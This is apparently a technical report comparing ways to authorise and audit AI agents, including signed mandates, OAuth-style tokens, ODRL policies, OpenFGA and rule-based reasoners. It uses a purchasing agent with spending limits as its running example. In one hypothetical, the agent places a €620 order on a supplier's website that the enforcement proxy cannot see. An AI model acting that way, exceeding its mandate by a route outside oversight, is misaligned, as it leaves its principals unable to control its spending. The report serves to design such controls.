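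Racioppi limits ratification to logged actions that the proxy denied or escalated. A firm could not ratify agent A's purchase of a chair through a browser, because the proxy would not have logged it. The firm might well want to, since it would already have the chair and the bill.

Later approval is useful as evidence only if nobody can quietly edit the earlier entry. Each log record contains the time, the call, the mandate, the outcome and the result of each test. It also contains a hash, a short code that a mathematical function computes from the data and that changes when the data change:

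$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $r_i$ is the content of record $i$ without its own hash, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the previous record, and $\parallel$ joins the two before hashing. If someone changes Monday's "deny" to "permit", the recomputed hashes for Monday's record and every later record will no longer match the stored ones.

The firm runs the log, so it could recompute every hash. To prevent this, the system regularly has an outside service timestamp a summary of the records. An auditor can then compare the log with the timestamped summaries. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could still suppress recent records before the next timestamp.

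### A plan without results

*Mandato* has an evaluation plan but no results. Racioppi describes the system as under construction, and the specification still has six open design points, including how quotas work when an agent delegates. The plan's targets are that the proxy adds a delay of at most 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of "auto" calls, and that every call that reaches a tool has a log record, even if parts of the system fail. Racioppi also intends to measure how long people take to confirm a call, how often they abandon the task, and how many of the rules pilot users need can be written in the small language.

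Racioppi presents the signing of a mandate as a legal act, but notes in the paper's limitations section that legal scholars and courts have yet to test this claim.

The paper maps the model to two articles of the EU AI Act that set duties for high-risk AI systems, and says the mapping is indicative and not legal advice. Article 12 requires automatic recording of events, which the log would provide. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and the oversight class is relevant because the signed mandate shows who decided that a type of action could run unattended.

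The high-risk duties have not started yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Agent A would probably not count as high-risk, because buying office supplies resembles none of the listed uses. The firm might still want the log for its own audits.

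### A token from an authorisation server

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes an authorisation record for AI agents. It is an individual draft, meaning that its authors, who work at Alibaba and Cisco, submitted it on their own account to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not a standard, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The March 2026 version was set to expire on 17 September 2026.

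In their example, a user asks an agent to put something cheap in a shopping cart on the night of 11 November. The agent turns this into a rule with a limit of $50 and sends it to an authorisation server, the component that issues access tokens in OAuth. The server shows the user a plain description of the proposed operation. If the user agrees, the server registers the rule and issues a signed token. The agent presents the token to the shop's system, which applies the rule and carries out or denies the request.

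The token lists its issuer, the user, the agent, the system that should accept it and its expiry time. It also refers to the registered rule and holds evidence of consent, including the text the user saw, what the user did and when. Mandato has no field for what the principal saw on screen. That evidence would help if the purchasing manager said she had asked for "cheap" stationery and never agreed to €200 an order.

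A separate audit field shows how much interpretation went into turning the request into a rule. The draft says that this audit trail records the user's original words, but the fields in its example do not contain them. The agent may add a reference to the original request, such as a hash.

The two models differ in who writes the limits and who signs them. In Mandato, the principal signs the grants. In the draft, the agent proposes a rule, the user accepts it, and the authorisation server signs the result. In the draft's example, the server's address is at the online shop. If agent A used the same arrangement, Alder would provide the evidence of what its own customer had agreed to.

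Agent A would also need tokens for Birch and Cedar. Each supplier could check its own orders but wouldn't see those placed with the other two. The firm would need a separate system to add up the spending against its overall quota of €1,000 a month.

The draft has no field for a quota and no class of calls that wait for confirmation. For a €320 order, agent A would have to propose a new operation and obtain the manager's consent to a new token. The draft also defines no procedure for revocation or ratification, though a token's short lifetime partly makes up for the lack of revocation. The example token lasts about thirteen and a half hours, whereas the manager's arrangement with agent A runs for months.

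The agent writes its rule in Rego, a policy language that can express far more than Racioppi's five tests. In a July follow-up, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, also an individual draft, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that this flexibility could let a compromised agent submit a rule that overloads the server or leaks data through outside calls. They recommend limiting the size of rules and the functions that rules can use. The July draft also moves the rules, delegation and the evidence of consent into separate companion drafts, so the format may well change again.

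Both drafts, like *Mandato*, keep the language model out of the authorisation decision, but they rely on the rest of the agent's software to behave correctly, including the code that builds and signs the proposal.

### A profile for the organisation's own use

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). An organisation fills in one profile for each use of an agent in a particular workflow. If the firm also used agent A's software to book travel, it would need a second profile.

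The profile has seven sections:

- identity and scope
- operating context, such as the users, systems and types of data involved
- authority and consequential events
- controls and how the organisation enforces them
- test evidence, and the results required before the agent may do more
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- sign-offs and the timing of reviews

The authority section classes actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited. These classes roughly match Racioppi's "auto", "confirm" and "forbid", but "conditional" is broader than "confirm" because the required check can be an automatic rule instead of a person's decision.

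The same section contains a register of consequential events, meaning actions with significant legal, financial or other effects. If the firm listed the €320 order there, the entry would record why the order matters, whether the firm can reverse it, what check it needs, who approves it and where to refer a problem. A Mandato grant records only that the order needs confirmation. It cannot record that Alder takes back unopened toner but not a custom-made desk.

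The team that will use the agent writes the profile with the developers. The deployment owner, who is responsible for the agent's results in the workflow, and an accountable risk owner must both approve it. In the office-supplies example, the purchasing manager could sign as deployment owner and the finance director as risk owner. The profile would then record that the finance director had accepted the risk of wasted spending. Mandato has no field for that decision, because only the principal signs.

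The profile is a document for people, and software cannot yet enforce it directly. The World Economic Forum says the profile should develop into a machine-readable format. For now, it has no formal decision rule and does not require a digital signature or provide for ratification. Organisations may include spending caps, but the profile does not define how to keep a running total of spending. It treats the withdrawal of authority as a procedure in which the organisation tests before launch that it can cut off the agent's access, and records the revocation when it retires the agent.

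| | Mandato | IETF individual draft | ACAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the record | the principal | an authorisation server, after the user consents | the organisation that uses the agent |
| Who signs or approves it | the principal | the authorisation server | the deployment owner and the risk owner |
| Possible outcomes for an action | permit, escalate, deny | execute or deny | permitted, conditional, prohibited |
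| Running quota | yes | no field | optional caps, no defined total |
| Revocation | signed record | not defined | operational procedure |
| Ratification | signed record | not defined | not defined |
| Evidence of what the person saw | no field | yes | no field |
| Acceptance of risk | no field | no field | yes |

The firm could use the profile to settle who decides what, then write the mandate from the profile's authority section. Somebody would have to translate that text into grants, and small errors would matter. If the profile allowed "orders up to €200" but the grant allowed only orders "below €200", the proxy would deny an order for exactly €200 that both the manager and the finance director had approved.

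## How are permissions, prohibitions and duties written so that a machine can evaluate them?

Racioppi designed the grants in *Mandato* for a single program. The firm's auditors, suppliers and other software would need a common language to read the same rules. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is the obvious candidate. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published version 2.2 as a Recommendation in February 2018. Most of its examples concern songs, films and e-books, but developers of data spaces, where organisations exchange datasets, have since adopted ODRL to control access.

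### The parts of an ODRL policy

In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a policy is a group of rules. Each rule links parties to an action, usually on some asset.

| ODRL term | Meaning | Office-supplies example |
|---|---|---|
| party | a person, group, organisation or agent with a role in a rule | the purchasing manager; agent A |
| asset | the resource that the rule concerns | the firm's account with Alder |
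| action | an operation on an asset | place an order |
| rule | a permission, a prohibition or a duty | grant G1 |
| constraint | a comparison that must hold | the amount is at most €200 |
| duty | an action that a party must perform | obtain the manager's confirmation |
| consequence | a further duty for a party that fails to perform a duty | explain a missing report to the finance director |
| remedy | a duty that follows a breach of a prohibition | cancel an order from a suspended supplier |

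An AI agent can be a party without any change to the standard, because W3C describes an agent as any person or thing that takes an active role or produces a specified effect. This is much broader than Ferreira's definition and would include a thermostat. W3C also requires whoever has a duty to be able to perform it. Agent A can ask for confirmation or send a report, but it has no money of its own, so it could not pay the compensation required in some of W3C's examples.

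### The unattended grant in ODRL

ODRL has several types of policy, and the manager needs an "Agreement", which grants rights from one party (the assigner) to another (the assignee). An "Offer" only proposes terms. Grant G1 is written below in JSON, a common text format for data. The example leaves out the header that links each term to its definition, and the prefix "ex:" marks names the firm would define itself.

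```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "ex:mandate-M-grant-G1",
  "profile": "ex:purchasing",
  "permission": [{
    "assigner": "ex:purchasing-manager",
    "assignee": "ex:agent-A",
    "target": ["ex:alder-account",
               "ex:birch-account",
               "ex:cedar-account"],
    "action": [{
      "rdf:value": { "@id": "ex:placeOrder" },
      "refinement": [{
        "leftOperand": "payAmount",
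        "operator": "lteq",
        "rightOperand": { "@value": "200.00",
                          "@type": "xsd:decimal" },
        "unit": "ex:euro"
      }]
    }],
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "ex:monthTotal",
      "operator": "lteq",
      "rightOperand": { "@value": "1000.00",
                        "@type": "xsd:decimal" },
      "unit": "ex:euro"
    }]
  }]
}
```

The operator "lteq" means "less than or equal to". The €200 limit is a refinement, which narrows the action itself, so the permission covers only placing orders within that limit. The €1,000 limit is a constraint on the whole rule.

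The firm has to define two of the terms itself in a profile, ODRL's name for an extension vocabulary. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) lists actions such as play, print and lend, but none for ordering goods. It has terms for the amount of a payment and the number of times someone has performed an action, but none for a running total of money.

Listing three supplier accounts as targets in ODRL is shorthand for three separate permissions, and W3C gives the procedure for expanding it. The manager wants all three permissions, but splitting the grant could triple the quota. ODRL's built-in counter records how often someone has performed the action of a single rule. If the firm defined its monthly total the same way, each permission would have its own €1,000 limit. The profile therefore has to define the total as all unattended spending across the three suppliers, including the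 order being considered.

For grant G2, the manager would attach a duty to the permission. The vocabulary has a suitable action, "obtain consent", which W3C recommends for case-by-case approval.

She can also choose what happens when a permission and a prohibition conflict. Suppose she prohibits orders from Cedar but leaves Cedar in the grant, a mistake that Racioppi's decision rule lets through. In ODRL, the prohibition overrides the permission if she has set the policy's conflict property to "prohibit". If she hasn't set that property, W3C's default voids the entire policy, so agent A can't buy from Alder or Birch either.

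### A policy as a database query

The ODRL Recommendation explains in ordinary language what a policy means, so programmers can interpret it in different ways. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) replaces that explanation with a database query.

A table of events can represent the state of the world, $\omega$. Each event $e$ is one row, and the columns hold features such as the time, action, actor and asset. A feature can also depend on other events. For example, one column could count how many times someone has already performed a similar action, and another could hold the monthly total.

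A rule $\tau$ is a list of conditions, each of which compares one feature with a fixed value. The permission to order from Alder becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tau_{\text{Alder}} ={}& \langle \text{Actor}, =, \text{agent A}\rangle \wedge \langle \text{Action}, =, \text{place order}\rangle \wedge \langle \text{Asset}, =, \text{Alder account}\rangle \\
& \wedge \langle \text{Amount}, \le, 200\rangle \wedge \langle \text{Total}, \le, 1000\rangle
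\end{aligned}
$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The expression $\mathrm{match}(\tau, e)$ is true when event $e$ satisfies every condition of $\tau$.

In the basic version, which Salas and colleagues call ODRL Lite, a policy consists of a set $P$ of permissions, a set $F$ of prohibitions and a set $O$ of obligations. The log violates the policy if any of three statements is true. The first concerns permissions:

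$$\exists e \Big( \omega(e) \wedge \bigwedge_{\tau \in P} \neg\,\mathrm{match}(\tau, e) \Big)$$

In words, the log contains an event that matches no permission. The second concerns prohibitions:

$$\exists e \Big( \omega(e) \wedge \bigvee_{\tau \in F} \mathrm{match}(\tau, e) \Big)$$

The log contains an event that matches at least one prohibition. The third concerns obligations:

$$\bigvee_{\tau \in O} \neg \exists e \big( \omega(e) \wedge \mathrm{match}(\tau, e) \big)$$

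For at least one obligation, the log contains no event that matches it.

All three are ordinary database queries, which a programmer can write in SQL or in SPARQL, the query language for graphs of triples.

### Three orders in March

Suppose the policy contains the three permissions of G1 and a permission to send reports. The finance director has suspended Cedar, so it also prohibits orders from Cedar from 10 March. Finally, it obliges agent A to send the finance director a spending report by 31 March. On 1 April, the log has three rows, all with agent A as the actor:

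| Event | Date | Action | Asset | Amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | place order | Alder account | €180 | €180 |
| 2 | 12 March | place order | Cedar account | €150 | €330 |
| 3 | 20 March | place order | Birch account | €620 | €950 |

Agent A placed the third order on Birch's public website, where the firm's proxy could not stop it. The IT department used the invoice to add the order to the log.

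Event 1 satisfies every condition of $\tau_{\text{Alder}}$ and matches no prohibition. Event 2 matches the permission for Cedar because the amount and the total are both low enough. It also matches the prohibition, so the second query returns it. The first query returns event 3 because €620 exceeds the limit in every permission. The third query finds that no row records a report. The log therefore contains all three kinds of policy violation.

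The same queries could in principle decide whether to allow an order before it goes through. Salas and colleagues note that software can add the proposed action to the log and test the result, provided that it can predict what the log would then contain. Taken literally, this would block every order agent A proposes after event 3, however harmless, because the violation stays in the log. An outstanding report would also block every order from 1 March, because the third query counts it as a violation even before the deadline. An enforcement point should therefore test only the new row against the permissions and prohibitions, and check the obligations separately after they fall due.

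### Missing permissions and missing events

The first query treats whatever the policy does not permit as a violation. This is the strong sense of permission, which suits AI agents. Salas and colleagues chose it because data sharing requires caution. Under this default, prohibitions mainly make exceptions to permissions. A firm that would rather allow whatever is not prohibited can add one permission that matches every event. However, it then cannot permit exceptions to a prohibition, such as "no orders from Cedar, except for envelopes", because any event that matches a prohibition still counts as a violation.

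The semantics is also closed-world, so it treats any event missing from the log as not having happened. This counts against agent A if it has sent the report but nobody has recorded it, and in its favour if it buys a chair through a browser and nobody enters the invoice, because the queries cannot find the purchase.

Blank fields have a similar effect within a row. Any condition on a blank feature is false. If someone leaves out the amount of the Alder order, the order matches no permission, and the first query returns it for a person to look at. But if a prohibition rules out delivery charges above €20, an order with a blank delivery charge does not match it and passes unless a permission also tests the charge. SQL, however, treats a comparison with a blank as neither true nor false, so a simple query for rows that do not satisfy "amount at most €200" leaves out the rows with no amount.

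### Duties that come before or after an action

The full version of the semantics uses the order of events. If permission $\tau$ has the duty $\tau'$, the policy is violated when

$$\exists e \Big( \omega(e) \wedge \mathrm{match}(\tau, e) \wedge \neg \exists e' \big( \omega(e') \wedge \mathrm{match}(\tau', e') \wedge e'_0 \le e_0 \big) \Big)$$

where $e_0$ and $e'_0$ are the times of the two events. Someone has used the permission, and the log has no earlier or simultaneous event that fulfils the duty. The policy must also permit the duty itself. Otherwise agent A would break the rules by asking for confirmation.

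This formula is too weak for the manager's purposes because it doesn't require the confirmation and the order to concern the same purchase, even though W3C intends "obtain consent" for case-by-case approval. Suppose she confirms a €350 chair on 2 March, and on 20 March agent A orders a €480 desk without asking. The order doesn't violate the formula, because the log contains an earlier confirmation. The firm can avoid the problem by adding a column that records who confirmed each order and requiring its value to be "purchasing manager", which makes the duty an ordinary condition of the permission.

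A remedy is carried out after the prohibited action. If the prohibition on Cedar has the remedy "cancel the order", Salas and colleagues take it out of the set $F$, so an order from Cedar counts as a violation only if no cancellation follows. Cancelling the €150 order would therefore clear it. The first query would still return the €620 order from Birch after a cancellation, even if the firm attached a remedy to large orders, because no permission covers that order.

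An obligation can allow for lateness by including a consequence, such as having to send the finance director an explanation. If agent A sends its March report late, on 4 April, and also sends the explanation, it satisfies the policy.

### Checking one policy against another

Salas and colleagues also compare policies before anyone acts on them. Policy $p$ is contained in policy $p'$, written $p \sqsubseteq p'$, if every log that satisfies $p$ also satisfies $p'$. Suppose agent A's software requests a policy $p^r$ and the firm's limits form the policy $p^o$. The request conflicts with the limits if $p^r \not\sqsubseteq p^o$. A request for orders of up to €150 from Alder is contained in G1, but one for up to €250 is not.

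In ODRL Lite, such a request can provably fail in only two ways if both policies are consistent, meaning that no rule in them contradicts another. Either the request permits something that the firm's policy does not, or it leaves out an obligation that the firm imposes. A request for €150 orders would therefore still fail if it omitted the monthly report. Software based on this result already supports negotiations over data in a research project on data marketplaces.

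Containment covers every log that could arise, whereas evaluation judges only the events in one log. Containment works the same way whether a person or a language model drafted the request. It could also help when agents pass on authority, since ODRL has an action for granting use to third parties but no general rule that the onward grant must be narrower.

Comparing a request with the rules is difficult when only several rules together cover it. Suppose one clerk writes a permission for orders up to €100 and another writes one for orders above €100 and up to €200. Agent A requests permission for orders above €50 and up to €150. Neither permission covers all of the request, but the two together do.

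*ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) compares rules by cutting them all at the same points, which in the example are €50, €100, €150 and €200. The two permissions become eight pieces: below €50, exactly €50, between €50 and €100, exactly €100, and so on up to exactly €200. The request becomes four pieces, from "between €50 and €100" to "exactly €150". The software then only has to check whether each piece of the request is identical to one of the permitted pieces. All four are, so the permissions cover the request.

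Cutting also removes prohibitions from a policy, so tools that can handle only permissions can use it. The software splits the permission to order from Cedar into permissions for orders before, on and after 10 March. The prohibition covers the last two, so the software deletes them and keeps only the first.

The method does not split obligations, because splitting one can change what it requires. In the paper's example, an obligation to pay more than €10 is cut at €20 and becomes three obligations, which together require three payments. The method also excludes conditions on sets, so a condition that the supplier belongs to a list would have to become separate rules. G1 already has one permission per supplier.

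The proof that cutting preserves a rule's meaning also doesn't seem to cover blank fields. Suppose G1 sets no limit on delivery charges, but another rule mentions a charge of €20. The method cuts G1 into pieces for charges below, at and above €20. An order with a blank delivery charge matched G1 before the cut, but it matches none of the pieces, because a blank fails every comparison.

The number of pieces can grow quickly as features are added. In the worst case, a feature with $k$ cutting points produces $2k+1$ pieces, and the counts for different features are multiplied together. With four cutting points each, three features give $9^3 = 729$ pieces and six give $9^6 = 531{,}441$. Agent A's rules use few features, so the firm could probably handle the number of pieces. Salas and colleagues have published a prototype but have not yet measured its performance.

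### Disagreement over what the terms mean

A query gives a definite answer only if everyone agrees on what belongs in each column. *Towards ODRL 3.0*, a May 2026 workshop paper by Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues, criticises ODRL 2.2 for defining its terms in a few sentences of prose. The paper gives the example of a band that wants to prohibit downloads of its songs in the United States. ODRL has a term for a geographical area but does not specify whether the rule concerns the listener's location, the listener's citizenship or the server's location.

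Agent A's €200 limit has the same problem. The vocabulary defines "payAmount" as the amount of a financial payment, which leaves open whether delivery charges count towards the limit. Two evaluators could both follow the standard and disagree about whether the order is within the limit.

ODRL's editors have replied that the communities that use the language should define such terms in profiles. Termont and colleagues object that every field would then have its own vocabulary, and its evaluators could not work with those of other fields. Leaving the terms to profiles is good enough inside one firm, which can write the profile and choose the software, but much less so if Alder, Birch and Cedar have to apply the firm's policy themselves. Termont and colleagues would require the author of each term to specify, in a standard format, what the term measures and where its value comes from.

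Termont and colleagues also find the distinction between refinements and constraints unclear. The editors explain that a constraint describes the conditions under which a rule takes effect, while a refinement narrows the action or selects members of a group. Termont and colleagues answer that the position of a condition no longer matters once its meaning is precise. The formal semantics supports them for agent A, because the limits on the amount and the total become conditions in the same list even though they are in different places in the JSON.

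Two other criticisms concern rules that ODRL cannot express. A rule about a collection applies to each of its members, so the firm cannot write a rule about its approved suppliers as a whole. ODRL also cannot combine several actions into one. Suppose the finance director wants to stop any agent from both placing an order and approving the invoice for it. If she lists the two actions in one prohibition, ODRL splits it into two prohibitions, so the agent may do neither. Termont and colleagues propose describing actions as events that can contain smaller events.

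Every action must also fall under either "use" or "transfer" of an asset, so creation is hard to classify. The editors have accepted this criticism and added an action for creation to a community vocabulary, but Termont and colleagues want a change to the model itself.

W3C's community group for ODRL is writing an official formal semantics, which was still a draft in May 2026. Termont and colleagues criticise the draft for describing the possible results of an evaluation without giving an algorithm that produces them. They also consider the existing academic versions, including that of Salas and colleagues, too narrow, because each uses purpose-made rules to handle only a limited range of conditions. They see promise in comparing policies and suggest building the other kinds of evaluation on that comparison.

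The academic versions also disagree about when an obligation that applies to several agents is fulfilled. Suppose the firm obliges its two purchasing agents to send a spending report. Salas and colleagues count the obligation as fulfilled when either agent sends one, arguing that it may be impossible to list everyone to whom an obligation applies. They say the formalisation by Bonatti, Fornara and Harth requires a report from both.

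Another open question is what software may infer from a rule. ODRL arranges actions in a hierarchy, in which displaying an image is part of "play". Salas and colleagues accept that permission to play includes permission to display, and add such implied permissions to the policy before running the queries. They call it debatable whether a prohibition on playing also covers displaying, but W3C's text states that the narrower action inherits both permissions and prohibitions. It gives no equally clear rule for duties.

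Shared tests should reduce these differences. Termont and colleagues describe a suite of 68 test cases and an accompanying evaluator. Each test case contains a policy, a state of the world and the expected result.

### Other policy languages

XACML, Rego and Cedar are better known among programmers who build access controls. (Cedar here is Amazon's policy language, not the supplier in the example.) XACML can attach obligations to its answers, such as an instruction to notify the manager, but they bind the enforcement point, not the agent. Cedar policies can permit or forbid, but they cannot express duties. A matching "forbid" always overrides any "permit", and Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits. Rego can return "permit, and send a report", but it has no built-in concept of a duty, so other software has to interpret the instruction to send a report.

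All three can apply agent A's €1,000 quota if another system supplies the running total. XACML has a standard component for fetching such values, the policy information point, and Termont and colleagues recommend a similar approach for ODRL.

Unlike these approaches, AgenticRei (2026) builds on Rei, a policy language written in OWL. It covers obligations, dispensations and rules for conflicts between policies. A dispensation releases a party from an obligation. For example, the finance director could excuse agent A from its August report while she is on holiday. ODRL has no class for dispensations, so the manager would have to replace the policy with a version that leaves out the August report.

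## How can software derive an agent's permissions from a graph?

The checks described so far compare the details of one request with a rule. The firm's graph, however, stores agent A's permission to order from Alder as two triples: agent A holds mandate M, and mandate M covers Alder. Software has to combine them, either by following the links between the account and the agent or by applying logical rules that derive new facts from the stored ones.

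### Following links

OpenFGA, the relationship engine that Ibrahim and Li build on, follows links. It needs a model, which defines the possible relations, and a store of tuples, which records the actual ones. OpenFGA's *Concepts* distinguishes direct relationships, which somebody has stored as tuples, from implied relationships, which the engine works out. For unattended orders, the firm's model could look like this (without its header):

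```
type agent

type mandate
  relations
    define holder: [agent with within_G1]

type account
  relations
    define covered_by: [mandate]
    define can_order: holder from covered_by

condition within_G1(amount: double, spent: double) {
  amount <= 200.0 && spent + amount <= 1000.0
}
```

The "can_order" line means that whoever holds a mandate covering an account may order from that account. The firm then stores two tuples. One links mandate M to the Alder account as "covered_by", and the other links agent A to mandate M as "holder", subject to the condition.

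Suppose agent A wants to spend €150 at Alder and has spent nothing this month. The enforcement point queries OpenFGA to check whether agent A has the relation "can_order" to the Alder account, and supplies the amounts 150 and 0. The engine starts at the account, finds mandate M, identifies agent A as its holder, and tests the condition. The condition is met, so the engine returns "true".

For an order of €320, the condition fails and the engine returns "false", just as it would for €620. A check can return only "true" or "false", so the firm would need a second relation for orders that the manager can confirm. The enforcement point would check that relation whenever the first check failed.

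OpenFGA doesn't keep the running total either. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* shows a similar condition that limits how often an agent may call a tool, and the caller has to supply the current count. This allows a timing error. If agent A has spent €800 and sends two €150 orders at the same moment, both checks may receive €800 as the current total. Both orders then pass, and the total comes to €1,100. To prevent this, the firm's software has to reserve the money for one order before it checks the next.

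The engine can also run queries, described in OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization*, that list everything an agent can reach or everyone who can reach a given object. If Alder reports a break-in, the IT department can list every agent that can order from the firm's account there.

### Applying rules to facts

A rule engine would answer the question about the €150 order with a rule such as this one:

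$$\mathrm{MayOrder}(x, s, a) \Leftarrow \mathrm{Holds}(x, m) \wedge \mathrm{Covers}(m, s) \wedge a \le 200 \wedge t + a \le 1000$$

Here $x$ is an agent, $s$ a supplier, $a$ the amount, $m$ a mandate and $t$ the unattended spending so far this month. The arrow means that the left side follows if the right side is true. The engine finds the matching stored facts Holds(agent A, mandate M) and Covers(mandate M, Alder), checks that 150 is within both limits, and derives MayOrder(agent A, Alder, 150).

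The two methods give the same result here because the rule describes the same path through the graph. Rules are more convenient when a decision depends on facts outside that path, such as whether the finance department is disputing an invoice from the same supplier. The rule's author can add a condition, whereas a link-following model needs a relation that connects the dispute to the account.

Rule engines often store their conclusions to avoid deriving them again, but the software then has to find and delete any that go out of date. If the manager removes Alder from the mandate, for example, it has to delete the stored conclusion that agent A may order there. OpenFGA works out implied relationships when a check arrives, so deleting the tuple normally affects the next check.

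### From registration to a decision

The Ericsson design of Abdelrazek and colleagues uses rules to derive permissions. It concerns a system that receives a goal for a mobile network, such as low latency for certain applications, and uses several agents to meet it. "Grounding" agents collect data about the network, other agents propose and evaluate changes, and an "actuation" agent carries them out. At present, all of them can read the whole shared knowledge base. This becomes risky when the agents come from different vendors, because an attacker who takes over one agent can read the whole knowledge base too.

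The vocabulary comes from TM Forum's *TR292I Security Ontology v3.7.0* (2025), a technical report mainly about expressing security goals for a network. Its authorisation concepts include a profile, which links an agent to a role, to the resources it may use and to the actions it may perform on them.

An agent obtains its permissions in five steps:

1. The agent proves its identity with a digital certificate, which also names its role, such as "grounder".
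2. It registers with the reasoner and submits the resources it says it needs. It writes them as triples with itself as the subject.
3. The reasoner works out the agent's role and assigns the role's default permissions, apart from any exceptions.
4. The reasoner creates an authorisation graph for this one agent. The graph holds the agent's identity, role, resources and permitted actions, along with attributes such as the goal it is working on.
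5. Each time the agent tries to read or update the knowledge base, the reasoner compares the request with that graph.

If the comparison fails, the reasoner ends the session and deletes the agent's graph. Under such a system, agent A would lose access to Alder, Birch and Cedar and have to register again if it asked a fourth supplier for even a single price. This limits what a hijacked agent can try, but an agent that makes an honest mistake faces the same penalty.

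### Testing the four rules

Abdelrazek and colleagues present four rules as examples of the logic. The first derives an agent's role $R$ from its function $F$:

$$\forall A\, \exists F\, \exists R \;\; \mathrm{AgentFunction}(A, F) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Role}(A, R)$$

The formula is intended to mean that an agent with a known function has the corresponding role, but as printed it is much weaker. It requires only that, for every agent, there are some function and some role that make the implication true, and an implication is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose agent A's function is purchasing and it has no role. If $F$ is network monitoring, the implication is true because agent A doesn't monitor networks, so the rule is satisfied without giving agent A a role.

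The formula also contains nothing that matches functions to roles. A version that does the job would be

$$\forall A\, \forall F\, \forall R \;\; \big(\mathrm{AgentFunction}(A, F) \wedge \mathrm{RoleFor}(F, R) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Role}(A, R)\big)$$

where RoleFor is a table that somebody with authority has drawn up. The firm would still have to decide what happens if the derived role differs from the one in the certificate. The certificate is the safer source, since the agent reports its own function but can't alter a signed certificate without detection.

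The second rule assigns a permission $P$:

$$\forall A\, \exists R\, \exists P \;\; \mathrm{AgentRole}(A, R) \wedge \mathrm{InitialPermission}(R, P) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Exceptions}(A, R, P) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Permission}(A, P)$$

The second rule gives an agent its role's default permissions unless an exception applies. Its quantifiers have the same problem as those in the first rule and need the same fix. The first rule also concludes "Role", while the second tests "AgentRole". These are evidently the same relation, but a program would need another rule to connect them.

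The repaired rule works as intended. Suppose office-supplies buyers can check stock and place orders by default, and the finance department records an exception that stops agent A from ordering during an audit. The rule then gives agent A permission only to check stock.

The third rule is a test for least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access it needs:

$$\mathrm{LeastPrivilege}(\mathrm{Agent}, (\mathrm{Subject}, \mathrm{Predicate}, \mathrm{Object})) \Leftarrow \neg\mathrm{WildCardValue}(\mathrm{Object})$$

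A triple passes if its object is a specific value, not a wildcard that stands for any resource. If an agent registers a need to order from "any supplier", the triple fails. If it registers 4,000 suppliers by name, all 4,000 triples pass, even though the firm uses only three. The rule blocks wildcards but doesn't measure how much access the agent needs.

This matters because the agent itself submits the list, and none of the four rules compares it with a limit that someone else has set. A faulty or hijacked agent could ask for too much and receive it. The firm could close this gap by granting only what appears both in the agent's request and in its mandate:

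$$\mathrm{Resources}(A) = \mathrm{Requested}(A) \cap \mathrm{Covered}(M)$$

Agent A could then still ask for less than its mandate allows, which is useful if a particular task needs only one supplier.

The fourth rule decides each request:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{AuthorizationState}(\mathrm{Agent}, \mathrm{Request}) \Leftarrow{} & \mathrm{ExtractRequest}(\mathrm{Request}, \mathrm{Pattern}_R) \\
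& \wedge \mathrm{PatternLookup}(\mathrm{Agent}, \mathrm{Pattern}_K, \mathrm{AgentGraph}) \\
& \wedge \mathrm{Match}(\mathrm{Pattern}_R, \mathrm{Pattern}_K)
\end{aligned}
$$

The reasoner extracts the request's triple, compares it with the triples in the agent's graph, and authorises the request if one matches. An order from Alder matches (agent A, orders from, Alder), while an order from an unlisted supplier matches nothing. But a €150 order and a €620 order from Alder produce the same triple. The profile can list permitted values or commands, but the paper doesn't define numerical comparisons or running totals, so the manager's limits would need further rules. The fourth rule doesn't repeat the least-privilege test, so it depends on the earlier steps to keep wildcards out of the graph.

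Abdelrazek and colleagues call the framework practical and scalable, but they give no figures for how long a check takes, how many agents one reasoner can serve, or how often it refuses legitimate requests. The delay could be significant, because the reasoner runs a check on every query.

### When should an agent inherit permissions?

OpenFGA derives permissions through inheritance. OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* illustrates this with a bug tracker, where one tuple makes an agent called triage-bot a member of a project. Members can read the project, and anyone who can read a project can read every issue in it, so that one tuple lets triage-bot read thousands of issues. Membership alone doesn't let the agent edit or delete an issue. The project's owners and the organisation's administrators can do both, while an issue's assignee can edit it and its reporter can delete it. An agent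 that belongs to the whole organisation can read every project, including those added later.

Abdelrazek and colleagues point out that much earlier work on access to graphs concerned social networks, where inheritance helps administrators manage a growing number of users. They ban inheritance because their agents differ more than their roles suggest. For example, one grounding agent collects data from phones, another maps the network and a third records power consumption.

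The ban on inheritance only stops an agent from gaining access to a particular resource because another agent with the same role has it. The second rule still gives every agent in a role the same default permissions, and an agent's profile can belong to a parent profile.

The choice between inheritance and explicit grants should depend on whether the firm would want an agent to get access to new items automatically. Suppose the finance department adds a fourth company to its list of approved suppliers. Letting agent A check that company's prices straight away is convenient and carries little risk. But the agent shouldn't automatically be able to place orders there, because the manager picked three suppliers and hasn't been asked about a fourth. Inheritance therefore suits reading within a well-kept hierarchy, where the members of a group are alike, while explicit grants suit spending, deletion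 and sensitive data. Even with inheritance, OpenFGA recommends project membership over organisation membership, and advises against grants that cover every agent.

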